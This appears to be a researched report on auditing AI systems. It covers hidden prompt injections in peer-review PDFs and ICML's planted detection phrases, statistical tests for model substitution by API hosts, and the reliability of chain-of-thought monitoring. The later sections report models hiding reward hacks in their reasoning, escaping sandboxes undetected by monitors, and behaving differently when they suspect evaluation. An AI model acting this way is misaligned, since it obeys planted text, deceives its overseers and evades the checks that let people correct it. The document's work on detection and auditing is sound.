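In July 2025 Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported such text in 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review). Most were in computer science, and their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Lin's own search found 18. Ten contained only a demand for a favourable review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The remaining three contained a detailed outline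 listing the strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention.

Lin regards 18 as a minimum. Authors could include hidden text in the version they submit for review and remove it before posting the paper, so a public search finds only papers that still contain it.

How well hidden instructions work depends on what the reviewer asks for. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own tests hidden text made no difference when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. Lin also gives a success rate of 98.6% for hidden instructions, but the same figure appears in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), where the instructions asked for an invented citation. A model may be more likely to add a harmless citation than to change its assessment of a paper.

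### One paper's route through review

One of the preprints was due to appear at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its co-author, an associate professor at KAIST, told Nikkei that the hidden text was inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn. The conference had forbidden reviewers to give papers to AI systems, and nobody has shown that a reviewer did so with this one. But suppose that one did, and that the submitted file contained the same text as the preprint.

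A reviewer who uploads the PDF to a chatbot and asks for a review sees nothing odd on the page. The reviewer could find the hidden sentence by copying all the text into a plain editor, but has little reason to try, and reporting it would mean admitting to a breach of the rules. The company that runs the chatbot receives the sentence in readable form, but among a vast number of other inputs. The area chair, who weighs the reviews of each paper, sees only a score and some paragraphs of praise, and one generous review is not unusual. The authors know about the sentence but have the least reason to report it.

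The organisers were in the best position to notice, because they held the file and could have screened it without knowing anything about the reviewer. Lin describes a suitable check, in which software compares the text extracted from the PDF with the text recognised in an image of each page. Words that appear only in the extracted text are invisible to human readers.

ICML learned of the hidden instructions only after it had decided which papers to accept. According to ICML's *Publication Ethics*, a preliminary investigation found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. The conference was about a week away and authors had probably booked their travel, so the organisers let the papers stand and reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee and board. They classed hidden requests for praise as scientific misconduct even though reviewers were not supposed to use AI, and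 compared such requests to offering a bribe to someone who is forbidden to take it.

A Waseda professor had defended the practice to Nikkei as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Lin replies that an honest trap would ask for something neutral or absurd, such as a review of a different paper. All 18 hidden texts would have benefited their authors. ICML drew the same distinction and allowed hidden prompts meant to detect AI use.

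### Marked PDFs

By 2026 conferences had adopted different rules. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and rejected papers that used them extensively without saying so. Lin reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence began giving every paper an official AI review, without a score, alongside the human ones. ICML set up two policies. Policy A banned any use of language models in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their prose, but not to judge its strengths and weaknesses or write the review. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers assigned nobody who strongly preferred B to Policy A.

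ICML then planted hidden instructions of its own, as its organisers describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and added concealed text to the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. They then searched the submitted reviews for the pairs.

The random draw protects honest reviewers because their writing habits cannot influence which phrases the organisers draw. The method of Rao and colleagues, on which ICML based its own, avoids judging style because a person who happens to write like a chatbot would be accused repeatedly. The dictionary allows about 14.4 billion pairs of phrases. If an honest review happened to contain ten of the phrases, they would form 45 pairs, and the chance that the organisers had drawn one of those pairs for that paper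 would be about 1 in 320 million. If a chatbot follows the hidden instruction four times in five, the drawn pair is hundreds of millions of times as common in reviews copied from the chatbot as in honest ones. The insurer lacked a feature like this, strong enough to settle the matter from a single text.

The number of possible marks matters because a conference checks so many reviews. One of the marks that Rao and colleagues tested was an invented citation, made from one of 9,999 surnames and one of 11 years. An honest review would match it by chance at most once in 109,989 cases. Across 10,000 reviews, however, the chance of at least one false accusation, known as the family-wise error rate, could reach about 9%. Rao and colleagues designed a test to control this rate and found no false positives in more than ten thousand reviews. For its reviews under Policy A, ICML calculated a family-wise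 error rate of 1 in 10,000. A person also inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned finding the mark.

The search identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. ICML deleted those reviews and removed from its pool the 51 reviewers who had written more than half of their reviews this way. Many of the 506 were reciprocal reviewers, who had to do their share of reviewing because a submission depended on it. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, linked to 398 of these reciprocal reviewers. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML may also give the names of people who broke its rules to other conferences and journals that ask.

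Agarwal and colleagues do not treat 1% as an estimate of how many reviewers broke the rule. The hidden text was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and anyone who found it could remove it. The method mainly catches people who upload the PDF and paste the model's answer into the form. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models included the phrases more than 80% of the time, but not always. A match also doesn't show which model wrote the review or what else the reviewer told it.

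The detector and the requests for praise both work because models follow instructions inside documents. If developers trained their models to ignore such instructions, authors could no longer use them to get praise from a reviewer's chatbot, and ICML would lose its evidence. ICML also put the marks in every submission, including those read under Policy B. Reviewers who were allowed to use a language model were therefore giving it the organisers' instructions, although ICML took no action against them.

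### What the full input would have contained

The changes to Grok came from inside the provider and affected everyone who used the bot, while the hidden text in the manuscripts came from outsiders and affected only people who gave those files to a model. Proving which model had run would not have revealed either, just as it would not have revealed the Claude Code changes of spring 2026.

A log of the full input would have contained the text that caused the behaviour. For Grok, it would have included the system prompt as the model received it, with the instruction added in May or the outdated lines added in July. Comparing entries from before and after 3:15 a.m. on 14 May would have isolated the new text in minutes. Identifying the employee who added it would have required a record of who edited the prompt. A line's presence in the prompt also doesn't prove that it caused the behaviour, so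 xAI needed ablations in July.

The useful log for a review is the one kept by the reviewer's chatbot service, and it has to contain the text extracted from the PDF. If it contains only the PDF, an auditor who opens the file sees the same page as the reviewer, with the instructions still hidden. The conference has no access to that log, so its practical options are to screen files when they arrive or to make AI review official and run the model itself.

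The insurer is in a similar position to the conference. A policyholder could hide a sentence in the repair estimate asking for the claim to be paid, and the contractor's system would read it. The insurer could screen the estimate for hidden text if the contractor passed on the original file. To learn which prompt the contractor had given the system that day, the insurer would need the contractor's log.

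Even a complete input log can't explain every change in a model's answers. When Grok's answers softened in April 2025, a log could have shown whether the prompt was really unchanged and whether Grok was retrieving different posts. If neither had changed, the cause would have been in the model or the software that ran it, and finding it would have required testing those directly.

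## Testing whether an API serves the model it advertises

Model substitution means serving a different or degraded model under the name of the advertised one. Hosts can save money this way, because a smaller model, or the same model at fewer bits per weight, costs less to run. Customers who see only text can't easily detect the change. Some substitution may be fraud, but an overloaded host may also redirect requests to whichever model has spare capacity, or a host may misconfigure its software.

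To look for substitution, a customer can compare many of the service's answers with answers from a copy of the model that it trusts.

### Comparing two samples

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat checking an API's model as a standard statistical problem. The tester draws one sample of texts from an endpoint (the address that receives requests for a particular model) and another from the reference weights, which anyone can download for Meta's Llama models. The tester then checks whether both samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

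To measure the difference, Gao and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two texts are. Theirs lines up two texts and counts the positions at which they agree. The MMD compares similarity within each sample with similarity between the samples:

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two texts from the reference, y and y′ are two texts from the endpoint, and E is the average over such pairs. If the two sources are the same, a text from one is, on average, as similar to a text from the other as to another text from its own source, so the MMD is zero.

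Suppose a claims question has two possible answers, "repair" and "write-off", and the kernel is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The advertised model answers "repair" 60% of the time and the substitute 40%. Two answers from the advertised model match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, as do two answers from the substitute. One answer from each matches with probability 0.48. The MMD is therefore 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08.

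Two samples from the same model will differ slightly, so the tester has to know how large an MMD could arise by chance. One method is to pool the texts, split them randomly into two groups and recalculate the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If only 1% of the splits give an MMD as large as the original, the original difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue, and drew an average of ten continuations per prompt. The test's power, meaning the probability that it flags a service that differs from the advertised model, had a median of 77.4%. The test readily detected 4-bit and 8-bit versions but had much less power to tell 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

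"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?", by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, reports a summer 2024 audit of 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, for four Llama models. The test flagged eleven endpoints as deviating from Meta's weights. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one would be expected by chance. The flagged endpoints included all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four, while every endpoint at Microsoft's Azure and at Together AI passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses. Each test cost less than a dollar.

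An API's outputs can deviate from the reference even when it serves the advertised model. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were, but they looked like Llama outputs with less variety. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, Perplexity's version gave the same publisher and year in all three printed examples, whereas the continuations from Meta's weights varied. A host with the right weights could produce this pattern by ignoring the requested temperature and using a lower one.

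### How many queries a test needs

A host that wants to save money without being caught can substitute another model on only some requests, which makes detection much harder. Suppose a tester knows that the advertised model answers "repair" to the claims question 60% of the time, and raises an alarm if the endpoint gives that answer too rarely. The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the substitution. This takes about 37 queries if the host swaps every request, but about 3,700 if it swaps one in ten.

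The share of "repair" answers in n queries varies by chance, with a standard error of σ/√n, where σ = √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. To keep false alarms at 5%, the tester sets the threshold 1.645 standard errors below 60%. For an 80% chance of landing below that threshold, the endpoint's true share has to be a further 0.84 standard errors lower. The gap between the two services must therefore be about 2.49 standard errors. If d is the difference between the two models and f is the fraction of requests that the host swaps, the gap is f × d, so:

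n ≈ (2.49σ / fd)²

With d = 0.2 and f = 1, n is about 37. With f = 0.1, the endpoint answers "repair" 58% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, the MMD falls from 0.08 to 0.0008, and n grows a hundredfold to about 3,700. The number of queries rises with the inverse square of the fraction swapped, so halving that fraction quadruples n. If the tester has to estimate the advertised model's 60% rate from an equally large sample, each of the two samples needs roughly 2n queries.

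The rule assumes that the host swaps requests at random. If only certain topics trigger a change, the tester has to ask about those topics. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 to affect 0.03% of traffic. A tester sampling ordinary traffic would need roughly 400 million queries to find a difference of this size, while a tester who asked only about training infrastructure might need a few dozen.

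The rule applies to answers that both models give often. If the substitute sometimes writes something that the advertised model almost never would, a few such texts are enough to reveal the substitution, and the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to 1/f. Some of the later tests use this.

### What a determined host can get away with

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the available checks against a host trying to avoid detection. Asking the model to identify itself worked badly. Models could usually name their family and developer but not their size or precision, and a system prompt saying "You are LLaMA" led models from other developers to give the wrong name. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at telling full-precision models from 8-bit versions. Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice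 exam covering many subjects, barely changed between full precision (78.2%) and 8 bits (77.8%).

The MMD test did better when the host replaced a large model entirely, but when an 8-bit version supplied only 20% of the answers, it flagged a substitution no more often than it would by chance. A host can also recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model, while using a cheaper one for all other questions.

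A tester also cannot verify the model just by switching off randomness and looking for identical text. Cai and colleagues set several services to always choose the most likely token and compared their outputs with those of local copies. Across 100 queries, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because different hardware and software perform the calculations slightly differently.

Token probabilities are much more informative than the text, since even quantisation changes them. But in March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed did not offer them, and a host that wanted to avoid scrutiny could withhold them. Small differences in hardware and software also change the probabilities. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method available to users could reliably catch a determined host, and recommended hardware attestation.

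Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that is harder for a provider to recognise. The tester takes prompts from real user conversations and sends each one to the API only once. A local copy of the model answers the same prompt 100 times. For every answer, including the API's, the tester finds each token's rank among the local model's likely next tokens and averages the logarithms of those ranks to get a score. The tester then finds where the API's score falls among the 100 local scores. If the models are the same, it is equally likely to fall in any position, so over many prompts the positions should be spread evenly. If they bunch together, the service differs from the local model.

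Zhu and colleagues measured statistical power at every substitution rate from 0% to 100% and averaged it into a score between 0 and 1. With 100 API requests, their test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 on 4-bit versions of three small models, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the MMD test. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions. Hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safeguards were much easier to detect, with scores of about 0.86 to 0.90.

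On live services, the rank test and the MMD test mostly agreed. The exception was a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, which the MMD test flagged in every trial and the rank test in 19%. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer. The MMD kernel compares texts position by position, so the missing space misaligned the rest of the text. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

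### Fingerprints from random numbers

The rank test requires a copy of the weights, so testers can't use it on closed models. A fingerprint needs only a second endpoint that the tester trusts, such as the developer's own.

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. A tester can therefore check an endpoint by asking it for random choices and comparing its distribution of answers with that of a trusted endpoint for the advertised model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and GPT-4o mostly alternated between 37, 42 and 57. Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models, and collecting all the answers cost less than $35.

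Using all 40 combinations of question and language, this method had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same share of impostors. With eight combinations and about 120 requests, the rate was 10.6%. That is impressive for so little text, but rather high as a basis for an accusation. If one endpoint in 20 really served a different model, only about 40% of the endpoints flagged by the full version would be serving one.

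The trials behind the 7.3% compared samples from the same mix of hosts. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of hosts offering the same model. Ten of these pairs were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner does not treat this as proof of fraud, because updated weights, permitted quantisation or caching could also explain it. The method excludes models that must reason before they answer, including some of the most capable closed models, because their visible word comes from a different process.

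*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The test uses five multiple-choice questions and 250 requests, and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models the researchers priced. A tester who has fingerprints of likely substitutes can also estimate which one the relay is using and for what share of requests. The researchers caution that a tester cannot tell from a difference alone whether the relay has substituted a model, added a tool or search function, or otherwise changed how it runs the model.

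Buyers who reach models through unofficial services have good reason to test them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. They examined 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed fingerprint checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly on a medical exam through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the unofficial services. A drop that large matters to users whatever the cause, but Zhang and colleagues call a service's claim deceptive only where the fingerprint matches a different, specific model. Even then, they treat the match as evidence of substitution, not as proof that it happened or that the operator intended it.

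### When an honest host fails the test

A statistical test can provide evidence against a null hypothesis, here that the host is honest. The simplest version assumes that an honest host behaves exactly like one reference copy of the model. Many honest hosts behave differently because they may choose their own default temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition, use 8-bit weights or add a system prompt, all of which change the answers. Under the strict definition of a model, temperature and system prompts are not part of it, so changing them does not count as substitution.

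A composite null hypothesis allows for this by covering a set of legitimate configurations. The tester rejects the host's claim only if none of them can explain the answers. Gao and colleagues used a small set, flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights.

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test can wrongly flag honest hosts at a high rate if its null hypothesis covers too few of the model's reasonable configurations. Lu and colleagues ran the genuine Qwen3.5-27B in nine such configurations and applied six existing tests. The MMD and rank tests flagged every audit in which the host had switched off the model's reasoning mode. When Lu and colleagues compared their own evidence with the default configuration alone, they wrongly flagged 68.6% of honest audits of this model. Allowing for all nine configurations reduced this to 1.4%.

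Collecting more data makes false alarms more common. On average across the open models, the false-alarm rate for evidence from coding sessions rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four. Switching off reasoning changes a model's answers, and a large enough sample will reveal any real difference, even when the API is serving the advertised model.

Using a different kind of evidence may not solve this. *AgentProv* (2026) also reports that hosts' system prompts cause text-based tests to flag honest services. It proposes instead observing which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, and reports that this detected the substitute in all 630 model pairs it tested. But when Lu and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description, it flagged 20% of honest services even in their default configuration.

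### Two ways to allow for honest variation

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes that affect every answer from changes that affect only some. Raising the temperature makes all of a host's answers slightly less likely under the advertised model, whereas occasionally substituting another model adds a few very unlikely answers.

The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts to the API and uses a local copy of the advertised model to give each answer a standardised score, z, for how improbable it is compared with what that model would be expected to write. The tester then finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch balance around zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings, and counts the answers with a z above 3. To set the alarm threshold, Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations. For each configuration,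 they found a count that at most 5% of audits exceeded, and they used the highest of these counts as the threshold.

The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the study classed as honest. The study based that classification on what the hosts advertised and a short technical check, so it isn't certain that every host was honest. With 10% of requests swapped, the test had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings. The MMD and rank tests, adjusted to allow for the same configurations on short answers, had no power. An audit required less than 16 cents in API charges and a few minutes on a local chip.

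The closest substitutes remain difficult. When Qwen3.6-27B, from a third-party host, stood in for its successor Qwen3.8-27B on short answers, the probability of detection was:

| Requests swapped | 100 queries | 200 queries | 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| 10% | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| 25% | 40% | 73% | 96% |

When the older model came from its developer's own platform and gave longer answers, the test detected it in at most 7% of audits at any of these rates or sample sizes.

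The result also depends on the list of legitimate configurations. When Mei and colleagues removed repetition and similar penalties from the list, the false-alarm rate for the developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short answers. Even with the full list, the test flagged another host in 79% to 99% of audits. That host had told its customers that it added its own system prompt, but the list did not include that prompt.

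CertClaim, Lu and colleagues' method for testing coding agents, makes the list of authorised configurations part of the claim being tested. A "deployment contract" names the model and every configuration the host may use. The tester runs coding tasks in each authorised configuration, then gives similar tasks to the service. The evidence includes the order in which the agent inspects, edits and tests files, how much it writes, and its answers to separate probes. A single authorised configuration has to explain all of this evidence, so a host can't use one configuration to explain the agent's behaviour and another to explain its probe answers.

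CertClaim kept false alarms within its 5% limit, allowing for sampling error, in 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks. At a threshold that gave 1% false alarms, it detected 97% of substitutes on average. It was worse at detecting models made by blending the advertised model's weights with those of a closely related model, especially when the blend contained little of the related model. Some of these blends changed the agent's behaviour less than a permitted change of settings did.

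The tests differ in the access they require:

| Test | What the tester needs | Size of one audit |
|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Text from the service, and samples from the weights or a trusted endpoint | 200 to 250 texts from each side |
| Rank test | Text from the service, and a local copy of the weights | 100 requests, and 100 local answers to each |
| Random-number fingerprint | One-word answers without hidden reasoning, and a trusted endpoint | About 120 requests for the short version |
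| API-TAIL | Text from the service, a local copy of the weights, and a list of legitimate configurations | 200 requests |
| CertClaim | Control of the agent software, the weights or the developer's endpoint, and a list of authorised configurations | Six coding sessions and some separate probes |

The contractor in the insurance example could adopt the idea of a deployment contract without running CertClaim. If its agreement with the host specifies "Qwen3.8-27B, 8 bits or more, no added system prompt", a failed test is grounds for a complaint. If the agreement only names the model, the host could offer many innocent explanations for the failure. A very permissive contract would also protect dishonest hosts, because serving a 4-bit version would not count as substitution if the contract allowed it.

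### What the insurer could learn

The insurer can't run any of these tests on its own, because it receives only finished assessments and can't query the model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using summaries of a model's reasoning as evidence, and notes that outside users often have no control over prompts or sampling and can only check afterwards. The insurer could ask the contractor to test its host and hand over the raw answers, or negotiate the right to send invented claims through the contractor's system. Invented claims would look like ordinary ones, so neither the contractor nor the host could easily treat them differently.

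If the contractor uses a closed model, there are no public weights to compare it with. The developer's own endpoint can serve as a reference for checking a reseller, but it can't reveal a substitution by the developer, because the reference would change too. The contractor could save a sample of answers and repeat the test a month later, as Gao and colleagues suggest for detecting changes over time. A difference would show that something had changed, but not what. A good result wouldn't rule out faults in a product built on the API, such as those in Claude Code in spring 2026.

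The test conditions also have to match ordinary use. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that comparing answers from long conversations with reference answers from fresh ones can both miss a substituted model and wrongly flag an honest service. The tester should therefore compare answers to the same conversation history.

These tests describe a service over a period, not a single output. *DiFR* (2025) makes this point about the MMD and rank tests, which check whether outputs fit a distribution without reproducing the random draws behind a particular text. Suppose the contractor's tests showed convincingly that its host had swapped one request in ten during March. Each assessment from that month would have about a 10% chance of coming from the substitute, and the insurer would not know which ones had. An unusually surprising answer would not prove that the substitute wrote it,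 since API-TAIL's thresholds allowed an honest host between five and eight such answers in every 200.

Passing a check in one period similarly does not show that a service stayed consistent afterwards, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If a policyholder disputed an assessment from 14 March, a test the host passed on 1 March would make substitution less likely, but the host could have changed the model in between.

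## Written reasoning as evidence: Google's accidental penalty on a model's reasoning

A model's reasoning trace, often called its chain of thought, belongs to a single request, so it might show the insurer how the model reached one disputed assessment. Statistical tests can't show this. If the contractor's model ignored a photograph or guessed a price, the insurer might hope to find that in the trace.

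The finished trace becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can influence the answer, but it may not include everything else that did. A training run that Google described in October 2026 shows how far a model's reasoning can diverge from its behaviour.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. Models often find shortcuts, known as reward hacks, that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. A coding model may write a function that returns the values the tests expect. Developers penalise shortcuts when they detect them.

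Google's policy is not to apply such penalties to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) illustrates the reason with a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. The run was small, and no production model came from it.

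During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning traces. Meanwhile, features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the traces would have wrongly thought that the model was learning to work honestly.

Suppose a model takes the same shortcut in two attempts. In one trace it writes that it will return the expected values, and in the other it describes an ordinary solution. A grader that reads the traces penalises the first attempt and may pass the second, so training makes traces like the second more likely, even if the model has no intention to deceive. The model could also avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, but it would then lose the score the shortcut earns.

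A rough calculation shows how misleading the drop in hacking terms was. If shortcuts became 26% more common, as the features associated with them did, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Those the model didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to 801. Hacking terms declined much faster than mentions, perhaps because the model used fewer of them even when it mentioned a shortcut.

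In a comparable run, Google hid the model's thoughts, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation, although it compares only two runs. OpenAI gave a similar warning in earlier work on monitoring, under the heading "Stopping 'bad thoughts' may not stop bad behavior".

### What a clean trace is worth

Google could detect the change because it had many attempts from the beginning and end of training, and could examine the solutions separately from the reasoning traces. Someone with only one finished trace can do neither, and if the model took a shortcut without mentioning it, the trace looks like an account of honest work.

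Suppose the contractor's model takes a shortcut in 10% of its assessments, perhaps by copying the policyholder's repair estimate without checking it against the photographs. Suppose also that the model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. If 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned in the trace, an assessment whose trace mentions no shortcut has a 1.2% chance of involving one. If 36.4% go unmentioned, the chance is 3.9%. Both figures are well below 10%, so the trace is worth reading. But the insurer doesn't know which figure applies, because that depends on how the developer trained the model.

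Researchers distinguish faithfulness from monitorability. A trace is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI is the AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government. A monitor is usually another AI model that reads the system's actions, its reasoning or both.

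A monitor can detect that something influenced a model's answer even when nobody has established how the influence worked or whether the reasoning trace describes it accurately. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes an experiment with 398 exam questions. In one version of each question, the researchers added a hint saying that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. They then gave a monitor the question, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. The monitor correctly classified all 22 cases in a sample where the hint had changed half of the answers. The researchers also tried to find where in the model the hint took effect by transferring activations between runs, but no location they tested selectively controlled the behaviour.

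That monitor could compare the model's answer with the correct one. The insurer has no correct answer for a damaged car, so it would have to rely much more on the trace.

### AISI's measurements

On 2 December 2026 AISI published results from its pre-release tests of frontier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". An article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports the main figures.

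The first test measured how much a model can work out without writing anything down. Researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working, and rated each problem by their estimate of how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. A claims assessment probably involves no single step as hard as a 40-minute competition problem, so such a model might settle the decisive question without writing about it.

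AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over traces of tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when instructed, and AISI gave no figures for how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

In the third test, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what software can reach. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure was 32% for a newer model from an unnamed developer, code-named DERWENT, and below 15% for models tested earlier. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected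 in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

Models also sometimes behaved differently depending on whether someone was monitoring them. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. If the insurer sent invented claims through the contractor's system, a model that recognised them as a test might produce unusually careful traces.

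Developers report the same trend. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra. Outside researchers had already said that Astra reasoned less in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. Pachocki also co-wrote an OpenAI study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). It found that better text prediction and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these abilities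 imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

Earlier evidence was more reassuring. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that current reasoning models struggled to control their reasoning traces, even when told that someone was monitoring them, and had less control the longer they reasoned. But Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

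### When the reasoning is the main clue

Monitoring can also fail when a model's reasoning is the main sign that something has gone wrong, Science News reported in September 2026 (Brodsky, 2026, *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*). *A False Average* (2026), a study from the previous month, measured this effect in coding tasks by giving monitors reward hacks with reasoning rewritten to sound innocent.

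Rewriting the reasoning made no difference when the action was blatant. The monitor caught the agent every time it deleted the folder of tests. Among hacks with innocent reasoning, the monitor caught 20 of the 21 that touched the grading software. Four others never touched it, and each received a suspicion score of only 0.10 out of 1. Four cases are very few, but the pattern is plausible, because the monitor has little to go on except the agent's own account when the actions look normal.

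The study also measured how well monitors ranked hacks above legitimate solutions. It used the AUC, which is the chance that a monitor finds a randomly chosen hack more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate solution. Guessing would score 0.5. The monitor scored 0.62 with the rewritten reasoning, while a monitor that saw only the actions scored 0.73, so the innocent account apparently made hacks harder to detect. The title *A False Average* fits these results, because a monitor's overall accuracy can look good when most of the test cases include a blatant action.

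Car assessments are closer to the four hacks that the monitor missed, because the contractor's model reads some files and writes two pages, and none of its actions looks unusual. If it copied the estimate and then described a careful inspection of the photographs, the insurer would have to inspect the photographs itself to discover the deception.

A trace can also mislead when the model has no hidden task. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) argues that how easily bad behaviour is caught depends on how the experiment induces it. If researchers instruct a model to misbehave, the instruction tends to appear in its trace, and the monitor often flags it even when the model has also been told to conceal it. If something in the context only influences the answer, the trace may contain nothing to flag. For example, a model might give a higher valuation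 because an estimate is on a prestigious garage's letterhead. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that rationalised or biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to. It treats the monitor's detection rate as the final test, since a model can score well on every measure of reasoning quality and still evade monitors.

### Summaries and encrypted blocks

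Most of this research used full traces, which customers of the leading closed models usually don't get. The developers hide them to protect their intellectual property and limit information leaks. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models can supply a summary instead, but this leaves the customer one step further from the computation, because the summary may omit a shortcut that appears in the full trace.

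Some providers also return the full trace as encrypted text. The customer's software can't read this text, but sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. The contractor might therefore hold a summary and the encrypted text for each assessment, while the insurer would receive neither unless its contract required them.

In a later dispute, the provider could open an encrypted block from the contractor's log for an auditor, but the block doesn't prove that its reasoning belongs to the assessment stored beside it, or that the named model wrote it. Research from August 2026, whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, found that such blocks were not tied to one session, user or model within a provider's services. For a block to prove these things, the provider would have to bind it cryptographically to the request,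 the model and the answer.

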